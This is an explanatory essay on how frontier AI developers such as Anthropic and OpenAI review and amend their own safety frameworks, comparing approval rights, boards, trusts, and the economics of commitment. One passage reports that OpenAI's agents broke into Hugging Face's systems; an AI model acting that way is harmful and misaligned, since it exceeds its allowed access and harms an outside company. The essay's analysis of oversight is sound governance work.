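# Self-review of AI safety frameworks by the organisations that wrote them

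## What is an AI safety framework, and what does its author review?

An AI safety framework is a published document in which a company that trains the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other company policies cover lesser harms.

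The companies, usually called developers, write these documents themselves and decide when and how to revise them, subject to any legal duties. Each developer therefore judges the rules that restrain it, and may conclude that a rule is too lax, too strict or aimed at the wrong danger. When a developer loosens a rule, it may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a promise, and readers can rarely tell which from the new wording alone.

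### The parts of a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR lists nine recurring parts and counts how many developers include each. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, which are measures that keep users from exploiting a dangerous ability. Eleven cover securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve provide for some kind of oversight and expect to update their frameworks.

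The most common threats in these frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. But coverage varies: Cohere's framework deals with malware and unlawful discrimination, which are very different from mass-casualty weapons.

A conditional promise ties these parts together. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe how it should work in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The developer picks one measurable sign of risk and another that its safeguards are effective. If the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a matching level, and if the developer cannot get its safeguards that far, it should pause. Each such promise is a commitment, though commitments vary a good deal in strength. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts any statement that binds the developer to a practice as a commitment, with wording that ranges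 from "must" to "may".

### One threshold, from test to consequence

OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat of this kind, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

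Before each covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and check whether the model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

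Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the score alone does not decide this. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability.

If the group finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI must have security controls of a matching standard, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or reject the safeguards as insufficient and propose others. The chief executive or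 their designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Nearly every step of this procedure requires judgement. Someone has to decide what help is "meaningful" and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based this judgement on internal test results and expert assessments.

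OpenAI can also loosen a requirement without changing the framework's text. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### How the frameworks arose

METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it, with a policy that took effect on 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the policy paired levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) called the framework a public commitment that would "evolve over time".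 OpenAI followed three months later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it introduced as "a living document".

So from the start the authors reserved the right to revise their frameworks, though many readers seem to have missed this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in his own name, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. A policy that its author can revise is still a commitment, but its value depends heavily on how the author revises it.

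Governments then spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary safeguards in place and publish a safety framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The commitments were voluntary, like those made at the previous summit, where four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI safety institute that access.

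Four more companies joined after Seoul, which made twenty. Twelve of them now have a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had issued documents that METR did not count. Zhu found that seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, and that Anthropic had issued nine.

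### Four activities called "review"

Developers use the word "review" for several different activities, and a good deal of confusion follows from treating them as one.

| Review | What the reviewer asks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Framework review | Is the standard itself adequate? | A new text |
| Compliance review | Did the company do what its standard requires? | Corrected conduct |
| Model decision | May the company develop or release this model, with these safeguards? | Release, delay or stronger safeguards |
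| Risk report review | Do the evidence and reasoning behind the decision hold up? | A better report, or an open disagreement |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, provides for all four. For compliance, the company promises regular internal reviews and a third-party review about once a year. The third-party review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can report that Anthropic skipped a step but is not asked to judge whether the step was worthwhile. Decisions about models rest with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

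The evidence behind those decisions goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it the company describes its models' capabilities and safeguards, estimates the overall risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. External reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk further. Anthropic calls external review an experiment and requires it in only two situations. The first is when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that sits alongside the company's board, requests it. Changes to the policy itself follow a separate procedure.

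OpenAI has a more explicit framework review. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework requires OpenAI to assess the document's adequacy at least once every twelve months. It describes compliance reviews in a different section, but the two kinds of review overlap. If the yearly assessment finds that OpenAI has failed to adhere to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the company will write a plan to remedy the failure and update the framework "as appropriate", so it can resolve a mismatch between its conduct and the framework by changing either one.

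Of the four, only a framework review is aimed at the text itself, which changes only when someone with authority adopts a new version. The other three can supply reasons for a change. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, explaining that the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. Difficulty in following the rule had become a reason to change it. The change may well have been sensible, but confirming that would require checking whether the tests improved once the teams had more time.

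A developer can comply fully with a framework that is no longer adequate. In an invented example, a developer called Calder has a framework with one test for biological risk, a set of 200 written questions. Calder must add safeguards if a model answers 80% of them correctly. It wrote this rule when its models could only answer questions. Its new model scores 62%, but can also operate laboratory equipment and place orders with suppliers, which the test doesn't measure. Calder runs the test, files the report on time, collects the right signatures and releases the model without extra safeguards. An auditor checks every step and finds nothing wrong, because Calder followed its rule and reported the score accurately. To find the problem, someone has to ask whether the written questions still measure the danger.

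Suppose Calder carries out that framework review and drops the written test. Its scientists may have shown that the questions measure textbook knowledge and predict nothing about weapons, and they may be replacing them with something better. Or the next model may be about to score 85%, and the safeguards would delay its launch. The same sentence is deleted from the framework in either case, so an outsider would need to know what evidence Calder had, when it had it, and what replaced the test to tell the two apart.

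### Self-review is a matter of control

A self-review is a re-examination of a standard, controlled by the body that wrote it. Calder's review is a self-review, and would still be one if the company invited twenty professors to take part. Control depends on who starts the review, sets its scope, sees the evidence, decides whether the text changes, and publishes the outcome. The power to decide on changes matters most, because whoever holds it can disregard everything earlier in the review. The other four still matter because they determine what outsiders can find out and how awkward it is to ignore a good objection.

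By this test, OpenAI's yearly assessment is a self-review. OpenAI's legal staff weigh the factors that might call for an assessment and oversee any update. People inside the company propose the changes, and boards within the OpenAI group oversee important changes. OpenAI then publishes its own account of what it changed and why.

Outside ideas influence these frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it drew on external consultations and other developers' documents. It acknowledged that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's practice, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But OpenAI chose which ideas to adopt, and nobody it consulted could have made it include one it left out.

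Anthropic's external reviewers have a stronger position on paper. They receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. This gives the company less control over what evidence they see and what becomes public. But the reviewers have no vote on decisions about the model, and their job is to review the report, so they address whether the policy is adequate only if they choose to.

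In the opposite arrangement, outsiders run the whole review, but the developer decides what to do about it. Stelling and colleagues chose to assess twelve frameworks, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the scores, which ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Their external framework review includes detailed suggestions for every developer, but no developer has to act on them. The low scores do not prove that the frameworks are inadequate. The criteria come from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

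A review stops being a self-review when another body can reject the author's text or impose a different one. It is still a self-review if other bodies only have the right to be consulted or to criticise the text in public.

Other organisations also conduct self-reviews by the same definition. Legislatures amend their own statutes, regulators carry out post-implementation reviews (planned examinations of a rule after it has been in use for some time), and the committees that write technical standards periodically decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw them. What is at stake for a developer is very different, however, because relaxing its safety framework relaxes a restraint on itself, while a regulator's rules mostly bind other people.

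## Who decides whether a framework changes?

At Anthropic, a change to the safety framework takes effect only if the board of directors approves it. At OpenAI, the chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse the decision afterwards. The difference matters most when directors are busy or badly informed, because a board that does nothing stops the change at Anthropic but lets it through at OpenAI.

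Other bodies take part at both companies, and their rights are easy to overestimate. If a body has a right of approval, the change fails without its agreement. If it has a right to consultation, it hears about the proposal and can argue against it, but the company may go ahead anyway. If it only has a right to be notified, it may not learn of the change until after it takes effect.

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI added in May 2026.

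| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership or any of five named officers |
| Who approves it | Board of directors | Chief executive or their designee | Not specified; the legal function oversees the process |
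| Who only advises or receives information | Long-Term Benefit Trust (consultation) | Safety Advisory Group (recommendation); Safety and Security Committee ("visibility") | For material updates, the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland ("for oversight") |
| How often a review is due | No fixed interval | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |
| What the company must publish | The new text by its effective date, with the differences in a changelog | Nothing specified for updates | Changes and reasons for material updates, within 30 days |
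| Who outside management can block a change | The board, by refusing | The board, by reversing the decision | Not specified |

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer also carries out the policy, interprets it and receives reports of non-compliance, so he or she probably knows which rules cause trouble. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer's agreement is a weak check on changes the chief executive wants.

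The policy sets no date for its own next review. The officer proposes updates "as needed", and Anthropic issued four revisions in the four and a half months after it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider the whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 3.4 contains no such promise. Anthropic therefore chooses which parts of the policy to review, and a rule that nobody inside the company wants to reopen could stay unchanged for years despite frequent revisions.

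Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's framework in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company from focusing only on shareholders' profits. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and it does not manage daily operations. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader.

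The Trust has only this right to consultation on changes to the policy's text, but it has stronger rights over some other decisions. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers it selects for its Risk Reports. It also needs approval from both the Trust and the board for any Risk Report in which its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. As the policy is worded, however, management and the board could delete these approval rights over the Trust's objection.

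The Trust could respond, however, because it elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public, gives the details. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

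If the board approves a change that the Trust opposed, the Trust could replace the directors it had elected, and the new directors could refuse further changes. To restore the old wording, the new board would need a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, or would have to replace them. This would be a slow and drastic response to an argument about a definition. If the Trust's power has any effect, it is probably mostly before the board approves a change, because directors who know that the Trust can replace them have a reason to take its objections seriously. The strength of that reason depends on whether they think the trustees would do it.

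The trustees also share control of the company with its founders. Under the structure in the filing, the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, among them the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. One of the co-founders, Daniela Amodei, is both president of the company and chair of the board, so the board is not entirely separate from management.

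In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust keeps its power over the board only as long as those two groups tolerate it. The news reports on the filing describe the Trust's power over the board majority but don't mention such an override. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That would matter in a dispute over a capability threshold, because the trustees would have to judge the quality of the company's technical evidence.

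The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee may well examine proposed changes, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives it no separate vote on them.

### OpenAI's two committees and two documents

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, also reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework. It makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The same person appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

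The group does have the power to approve threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could happen. OpenAI's thresholds are based on these, so a threshold change that depends on a new threat model should need the group's approval. But the chief executive's right to act without the group seems to apply here too.

The Safety and Security Committee is a more independent body because it consists of directors. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports from management. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course of action. To use this power, the directors have to notice a change and conclude that it is wrong, but the Preparedness Framework does not require management to show them a proposed change before adopting it.

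In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the role of both committees rather loosely. It says the company checks whether its protections are sufficient at each stage of a model's development, and that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Version 2 of the framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The phrase may only be casual drafting, and a blog post does not amend the framework, but adding "may" to the framework itself would loosen that requirement.

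The Frontier Governance Framework has its own update procedure, in section 7. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer or the general counsel. The legal staff who run the process also decide which updates are necessary, considering factors such as new laws, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

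The part of section 7 headed "Update and approval process" does not specify who approves updates. OpenAI must present material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. This might mean that the directors can refuse an update, or only that they hear a presentation about it. The document sets no deadline for the presentation, so it guarantees only that the directors will be notified at some point.

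The document also does not define "material". If OpenAI classes an update as immaterial, it does not have to show the update to either board or explain it in the changelog. The legal function presumably decides which updates are material, since it runs the process.

OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the second document. The two documents differ in places, such as in the harm they cover. The newer one includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the older document's High threshold almost word for word. OpenAI has promised to keep the newer document up to date with its other policies, so it would have to amend both to loosen that threshold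 and keep its promise.

OpenAI's yearly review of the Preparedness Framework is hard to verify, because OpenAI does not have to announce that it held one, and a review that changes nothing still satisfies its promise to "review and potentially update" the text. A rewrite is more visible, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that one was under way. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

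In Version 2, OpenAI also expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two capability levels. Two weeks after Constantin's report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. The framework requires adequate safeguards for developing or releasing such a model, but it does not require a revised text, so missing the update would not by itself have delayed Astra.

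### How a company could loosen a threshold

Suppose a team at each company wants to change the threshold for biological weapons. Both companies currently ask whether a model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, and both can use several kinds of evidence to decide. Under the team's proposal, a model would cross the threshold only after such people had completed the dangerous steps with its help in a laboratory trial. A trial takes months, and the company could release the model with lighter safeguards in the meantime. The team may have good evidence that cheaper tests overestimate the danger, or it may want to meet a launch date.

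At Anthropic, the team must persuade both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose the change, and either can stop it by declining. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can object next, but the board decides and can approve the change anyway. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first read it that day, when they can only argue for its reversal. Employees could raise concerns sooner, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from voicing safety concerns in public.

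At OpenAI, the team's proposal goes to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group recommends against it because a model could do harm while the trial is still running, the chief executive can accept that advice or overrule it and adopt the change. Only the board can then stop the change, by reversing the decision. OpenAI's lawyers would also have to consider the matching tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. If they treated that update as material, they would present it to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI would have up to 30 days after making it to publish its reasons.

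If the chief executive opposes the proposal, it fails at either company. If the chief executive supports it, the officer and the board can each block it at Anthropic, but at OpenAI nobody can block it in advance and the board can only reverse it afterwards. On this comparison, Anthropic's procedure is the stronger restraint.

Directors' power is less clear when they want a stricter rule. Anthropic's board can approve or refuse what management sends it, but under the policy only the chief executive and the officer propose changes. OpenAI's board can "mandate a revised course of action", which at least suggests that it could order a change to the framework. Anthropic's board still has some influence, because directors of any company can put pressure on its chief executive.

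At both companies, the same people approve a change by the same procedure, whether it loosens a rule or tightens one. The procedure matters much more for loosening, because a company can usually exceed its framework without amending it. Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced extra safeguards and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It could adopt these whatever its framework required.

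### Changes that do not go through the amendment procedure

A company can also change its practice by revising details that the framework leaves to another document. Anthropic keeps many of its specific safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but the policy does not require either to approve changes. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it.

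Anthropic archives a Roadmap goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One archived goal was to build an internal method that would match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's public reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Because the archive preserves the original wording, readers can check the claimed result against the original goal.

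A company can also take the choice of tests away from its board. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often. That argument is reasonable, since directors are poorly placed to judge a biology test and outdated tests help nobody. But test results help determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so whoever can replace the tests also has some power over the threshold.

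Anthropic ran into this problem under that first policy when its staff replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's ability to act on its own, although one reading of the text required a policy update first. Anthropic disclosed this in 2024 and said it thought the new test was stronger and the risk minimal. It then reworded the policy to remove the ambiguity. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the person who helps propose amendments can also decide that a change doesn't need one.

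OpenAI has similar discretion. When it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, and a model that is not covered is exempt from the framework's safeguards.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Neither company's framework records a board refusing a change or requires the company to disclose a refusal. The changelogs list only the changes the company adopted, so readers can't tell from them whether a board turned down half of management's proposals or approved everything without discussion.

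Even a complete list of votes would be hard to interpret. If the directors never refused a change, management might have dropped its bad ideas because it expected objections, or the directors might approve whatever they receive. An outsider would need earlier drafts and the advice given on them to tell which explanation was right. Anthropic does not have to publish the Trust's advice on a change. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and its employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations on models, but not of its recommendations on the framework.

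The Trust has one public outlet, a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. The trustees could use such a commentary to report that they had opposed a revision, though the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require them to.

The published reasons for a change occasionally show who suggested it. Anthropic credits readers with spotting the unclear language that it corrected in version 3.1. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its powers over external reviews, but Anthropic does not say in its note on that version whether the Trust had asked for those powers or for broader ones.

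## What are the arguments for and against reviewing one's own standard?

The case against self-review is that a developer will loosen a rule just when the rule starts to matter. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The author of a strict rule bears its cost.
2. That cost is clearest when the rule is about to bind.
3. The author can then change the rule.
4. So outsiders cannot rely on it.

The same difficulty affects anyone who makes a promise and keeps the power to change it. Economists call it the commitment problem, and they have studied it mostly in governments and central banks.

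### The commitment problem

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams and levees to letting them flood, so they build the houses and the government pays. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one in advance but stops being the best once people have acted.

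In this example, people act on what they expect the government to do later, and when the time comes, the government treats their actions as settled and chooses again. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), this problem can arise without a conflict of interest between a government and its citizens, and without an unforeseen event. A developer does have a conflict of interest, which makes its promises harder to believe.

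Suppose Calder, the invented developer whose framework has a written test for biological risk, promises to hold back any model that exceeds a certain threshold, and a legislature decides that it therefore doesn't need to pass a law. Two years later, a model approaches the threshold. Calder has already had two years without regulation, and now weighs holding the model back against changing its framework. A legislature that foresees this will pass the law at the start, even if both sides would have preferred a promise that Calder could not break.

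Calder's freedom to revise can therefore hurt Calder. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that a majority of workers might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more if they expect to keep their savings, and the extra saving raises wages.

The parallel with the flood plain is imperfect because a legislature can reconsider if Calder breaks its promise, although Calder may release several models before a new law takes effect. The problem also arises only if someone acts on the promise. That might be a legislator, an employee who joins the company because of its framework, or a rival developer that adopts similar restraints.

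### How well the case against holds up

A developer that writes a strict safety rule for itself usually bears most of the burden, because safeguards take staff time and can delay a launch. The developer also gains from a good rule, since a disaster would damage its business, but most of the harm from a disaster that killed thousands of people would fall on others. The developer therefore receives only part of the rule's benefit. This imbalance is much smaller for commitments that take almost no effort to keep, such as publishing a contact address for safety concerns.

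The cost of a rule is also clearest when the rule is about to bind. When a developer writes a rule for a hypothetical model, there is no launch to delay. Once the model exists, the sales team can estimate what each week of delay costs, while the probability of harm remains uncertain. But evidence about the rule also arrives late, because scientists often learn whether a test measures the danger only by running it on a capable model. The developer may therefore be most tempted to loosen a rule just when it knows most about whether the rule is any good. I think this is the main reason it is so hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a rule or retreating from it.

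An organisation that writes its own standard can formally change it, as the amendment procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI show, but using that power can bring penalties. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, observes that independent central banks and fixed exchange rates restrain politicians even though politicians create them and could abolish them. Countries on the gold standard could leave whenever they liked, but often made great sacrifices to stay. Lohmann argues that breaking such a commitment has an "audience cost" because voters, investors or other governments notice and punish it. She rejects both the view that these commitments are unbreakable and the view that they make no difference.

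Outsiders can therefore rely on the rule to some degree. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat credibility as a matter of degree. In their model, a central bank makes the best plan it can, is tempted to abandon it, and does so with a fixed probability. Outsiders could think about a safety framework in the same way. Believing that a promise has an 80% chance of still being in force when it matters may be enough for a customer choosing between two suppliers, but is unlikely to be enough for a government deciding whether to leave protection against biological weapons to the company.

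### The case for self-review

Defenders of self-review argue that the developer that wrote the framework knows the most about the technology, that early rules contain mistakes, and that a developer may ignore a rule that is hard to amend, or decide not to write it at all.

An organisation that reviews its own standard knows a great deal. Calder's staff can study an unreleased model, see the raw test results and work out what each safeguard costs. Outsiders can go wrong even with good access. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission with the power to demand documents and testimony reported that NASA managers had violated internal rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the evidence, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that she examined the three most controversial of these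 supposed violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

But NASA's knowledge did not prevent the accident. Its staff knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Inside knowledge is also a better reason to consult the organisation that wrote a standard than to let it decide. Calder could give its evidence to another body and let that body decide, provided it had the skill to judge the evidence.

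Early rules will almost certainly contain mistakes. Lohmann argues that institutions need some way to adapt because unforeseen things will happen. This supports revising the rules, but not necessarily by the organisation that wrote them. Mistakes can also make a rule too lax, and a developer that only ever finds rules that are too strict is probably not looking very hard for ones that are too lax. Still, we shouldn't expect equal numbers of each. Zhu notes that no theory predicts an even split, and the people who wrote the first frameworks may have deliberately erred on the side of caution.

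Economics offers some support for the claim that developers would avoid writing rules they cannot easily amend. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the damage governments suffer when they go back on a commitment is a key reason they hold back from strong ones. A developer that needed outside permission for every amendment might likewise promise less. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write a vague one. However, a company may make an ambitious promise because it can easily withdraw it later, so an impressive framework is weak evidence that flexibility has produced stronger commitments.

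I think the more serious risk is that a developer will ignore a rigid rule. If Calder's staff think a rule is absurd but cannot change it, they may follow it to the letter and ignore its purpose, or persuade themselves that each new model falls just below the threshold. In either case, the rule would stop restraining them even though its text hadn't changed. If Calder amends the rule openly, outsiders can at least criticise the change. The defence of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite included a similar worry about rigid commitments.

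### How organisations misjudge and misdescribe themselves

Both cases treat the organisation that wrote the standard as if it were a single person, aware of their own actions. Large organisations are often unaware of what they are doing, and sociologists have two explanations for why an organisation's description of itself can be wrong.

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, as Zhu summarises it, is that specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the sum of its own deviations. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book on the accident, describes knowledge scattered among separate parts of NASA and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results. In a framework revision, the biology team might replace a test, the security team might delete a clause, and the lawyers might change "will" to "may". The person who writes the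 changelog knows the main theme of the revision but not every edit. The problem can also build up over several revisions, because each version may look only slightly different from the one before, and nobody compares the latest version with the first.

The other account is decoupling, in which an organisation separates the structure it displays from the work it does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt structures that their surroundings regard as proper, because doing so brings them legitimacy and resources, and then keep those structures apart from their daily activities. For example, a developer might set up an impressive safety committee but still make its real decisions elsewhere. Zhu attributes a related account, organised hypocrisy, to the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson.

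The two accounts predict different patterns in revisions. If structural secrecy is the cause, the changelog should omit many changes, but it should omit those that tighten the framework about as often as those that loosen it. Staff should be surprised by a complete list and have little objection to publishing a redline, a copy with every textual change marked. If decoupling is the cause, the developer should use the changelog to publicise new committees and reports and say less about what it loosened. A redline would help here too, but it would not reveal where the developer's conduct had departed from text that stayed the same.

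Zhu found signs of both patterns but does not infer intent, since changelog writers may be enthusiastic about the parts they added. Neither pattern shows whether a change was justified, because a developer can hide a sensible correction or announce a bad retreat in great detail.

### An illustration: when does weakening a rule pay?

Suppose Calder could save an amount S by weakening a rule. Outsiders identify the change with probability q. If they do, Calder loses reputation worth R and pays a penalty F, which may be zero. If Calder cares only about money, it weakens the rule when

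S > q × (R + F).

The numbers below are invented. Weakening the rule lets Calder launch a model three months early, which saves it $40 million.

| Situation | q | R | F | q × (R + F) | Does Calder weaken the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague changelog | 0.3 | $50m | $0 | $15m | Yes |
| Vague changelog, with a penalty | 0.3 | $50m | $20m | $21m | Yes |
| Redline | 0.9 | $50m | $0 | $45m | No |
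| Redline, but few people care | 0.9 | $20m | $0 | $18m | Yes |
| Redline, few people care, with a penalty | 0.9 | $20m | $30m | $45m | No |

A penalty does little if nobody notices the change. With the vague changelog, F would have to exceed about $83 million to deter Calder, but with the redline, the original R is enough without a penalty. Visibility alone may not be enough if the gain is larger. If the early launch were worth $200 million, Calder would lose only $50 million in reputation even if discovery were certain, so F would have to exceed $150 million.

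Calder could also announce the change, which would cost it the full $50 million. Suppose outsiders are angrier about a change they discover for themselves, so that R rises to $80 million if Calder hides it. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the change still costs only $24 million on average. Announcing it is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 62.5%.

However, the model has a serious limit, because its formula doesn't account for whether the rule is any good. Suppose the rule requires a safeguard that costs $40 million and protects nobody. With a redline and an R of $50 million, Calder keeps the safeguard, because dropping it would cost $45 million in expected reputational damage. Reputational pressure therefore prevents Calder from correcting a bad rule as well as from abandoning a good one.

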